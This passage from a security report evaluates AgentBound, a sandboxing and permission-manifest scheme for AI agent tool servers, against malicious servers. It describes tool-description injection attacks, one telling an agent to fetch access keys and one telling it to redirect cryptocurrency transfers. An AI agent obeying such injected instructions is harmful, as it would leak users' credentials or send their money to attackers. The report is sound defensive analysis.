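The team ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound blocked the attacks on eight, blocked some of the attacks on another, and did not stop those on the remaining five. One of the eight changed its tool description after three calls, adding instructions for the agent to read a configuration file and retrieve access keys. Blocking this attack did not require detecting the change, because the server had no access to that file. This is an advantage over testing, because a test result may no longer apply once the software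 changes.

These results depend on good manifests. The team wrote ten of the 14 manifests by hand while testing and generated the other four from the original, harmless versions of the servers. A user who installs an unfamiliar malicious server may not have a harmless version to generate a manifest from.

The delay is small. Containers added about 0.6 milliseconds to an average operation on a Mac and 0.3 on Linux. Starting a server took between 90 and 430 milliseconds longer, depending on the server and the computer.

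### Who refuses an overbroad claim

Suppose the user lets the wallpaper tool save files in a Wallpapers folder and contact one picture site. The publisher then changes the code to steal documents, as in *ETDI*'s example. Under AgentBound, the theft fails because the container does not include the Documents folder and the firewall blocks uploads to any other address. If the publisher leaves a permission out of the manifest to hide what the tool does, the tool doesn't get that permission.

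This reverses the usual incentive to understate access. A dishonest publisher now has to declare file reading and ask for the Documents folder openly. If the user agrees, AgentBound will grant the requested access, so someone still has to check whether a wallpaper tool has a good reason to read documents.

The manifest generator cannot settle that question, because it lists the permissions the code requires, and a tool that steals documents requires permission to read them. An accurate manifest would therefore include that permission and a reason for it. In this case, the manifest is useful mainly as a warning, and only if a person or an operator's policy acts on it.

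The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) warns that users may click through approval requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. As another approach, it describes directories of vetted tools, with a sandbox where users can test other tools before giving them access to real data. A company can also set limits in advance, for example by blocking every tool outside the directory from its Documents folders, but it then has to handle exceptions for tools that need that access.

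Since 74.1% of the popular servers read files and 83.1% use the network, at least 57% do both. A rule against the combination would exclude more than half of them, so which folders and addresses a server may access matters more than its general permissions.

### Mistakes and misuse within the permitted limits

An agent that reviews contracts badly needs the same access as one that reviews them well, so AgentBound has nothing to block, and the client has to judge the quality of the review.

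Misuse of permitted access can also look like ordinary work. In one attack that AgentBound failed to stop, a time server's tool description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to the attacker's address. The agent would then use a legitimate payment tool that was allowed to make transfers, and only the recipient would be wrong. The hidden copies sent by postmark-mcp would probably have got past AgentBound for the same reason.

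A client can reduce this risk by removing one of the permissions that an attack needs. The Frontier Model Forum discusses a rule that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A contract reviewer already has the first two, since a supplier's contract is both confidential and written by somebody else. The client would therefore have to block outside communication and let the reviewer return its answer only to the client. This works if the reviewer's model runs inside the same container. If the reviewer calls a model at an outside provider, it has to send the contract to that provider, and no setting on the client's machine controls what the provider does with it.

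AgentBound cannot confine a remote A2A agent, whose code runs on the publisher's server. The client can only limit what it sends.
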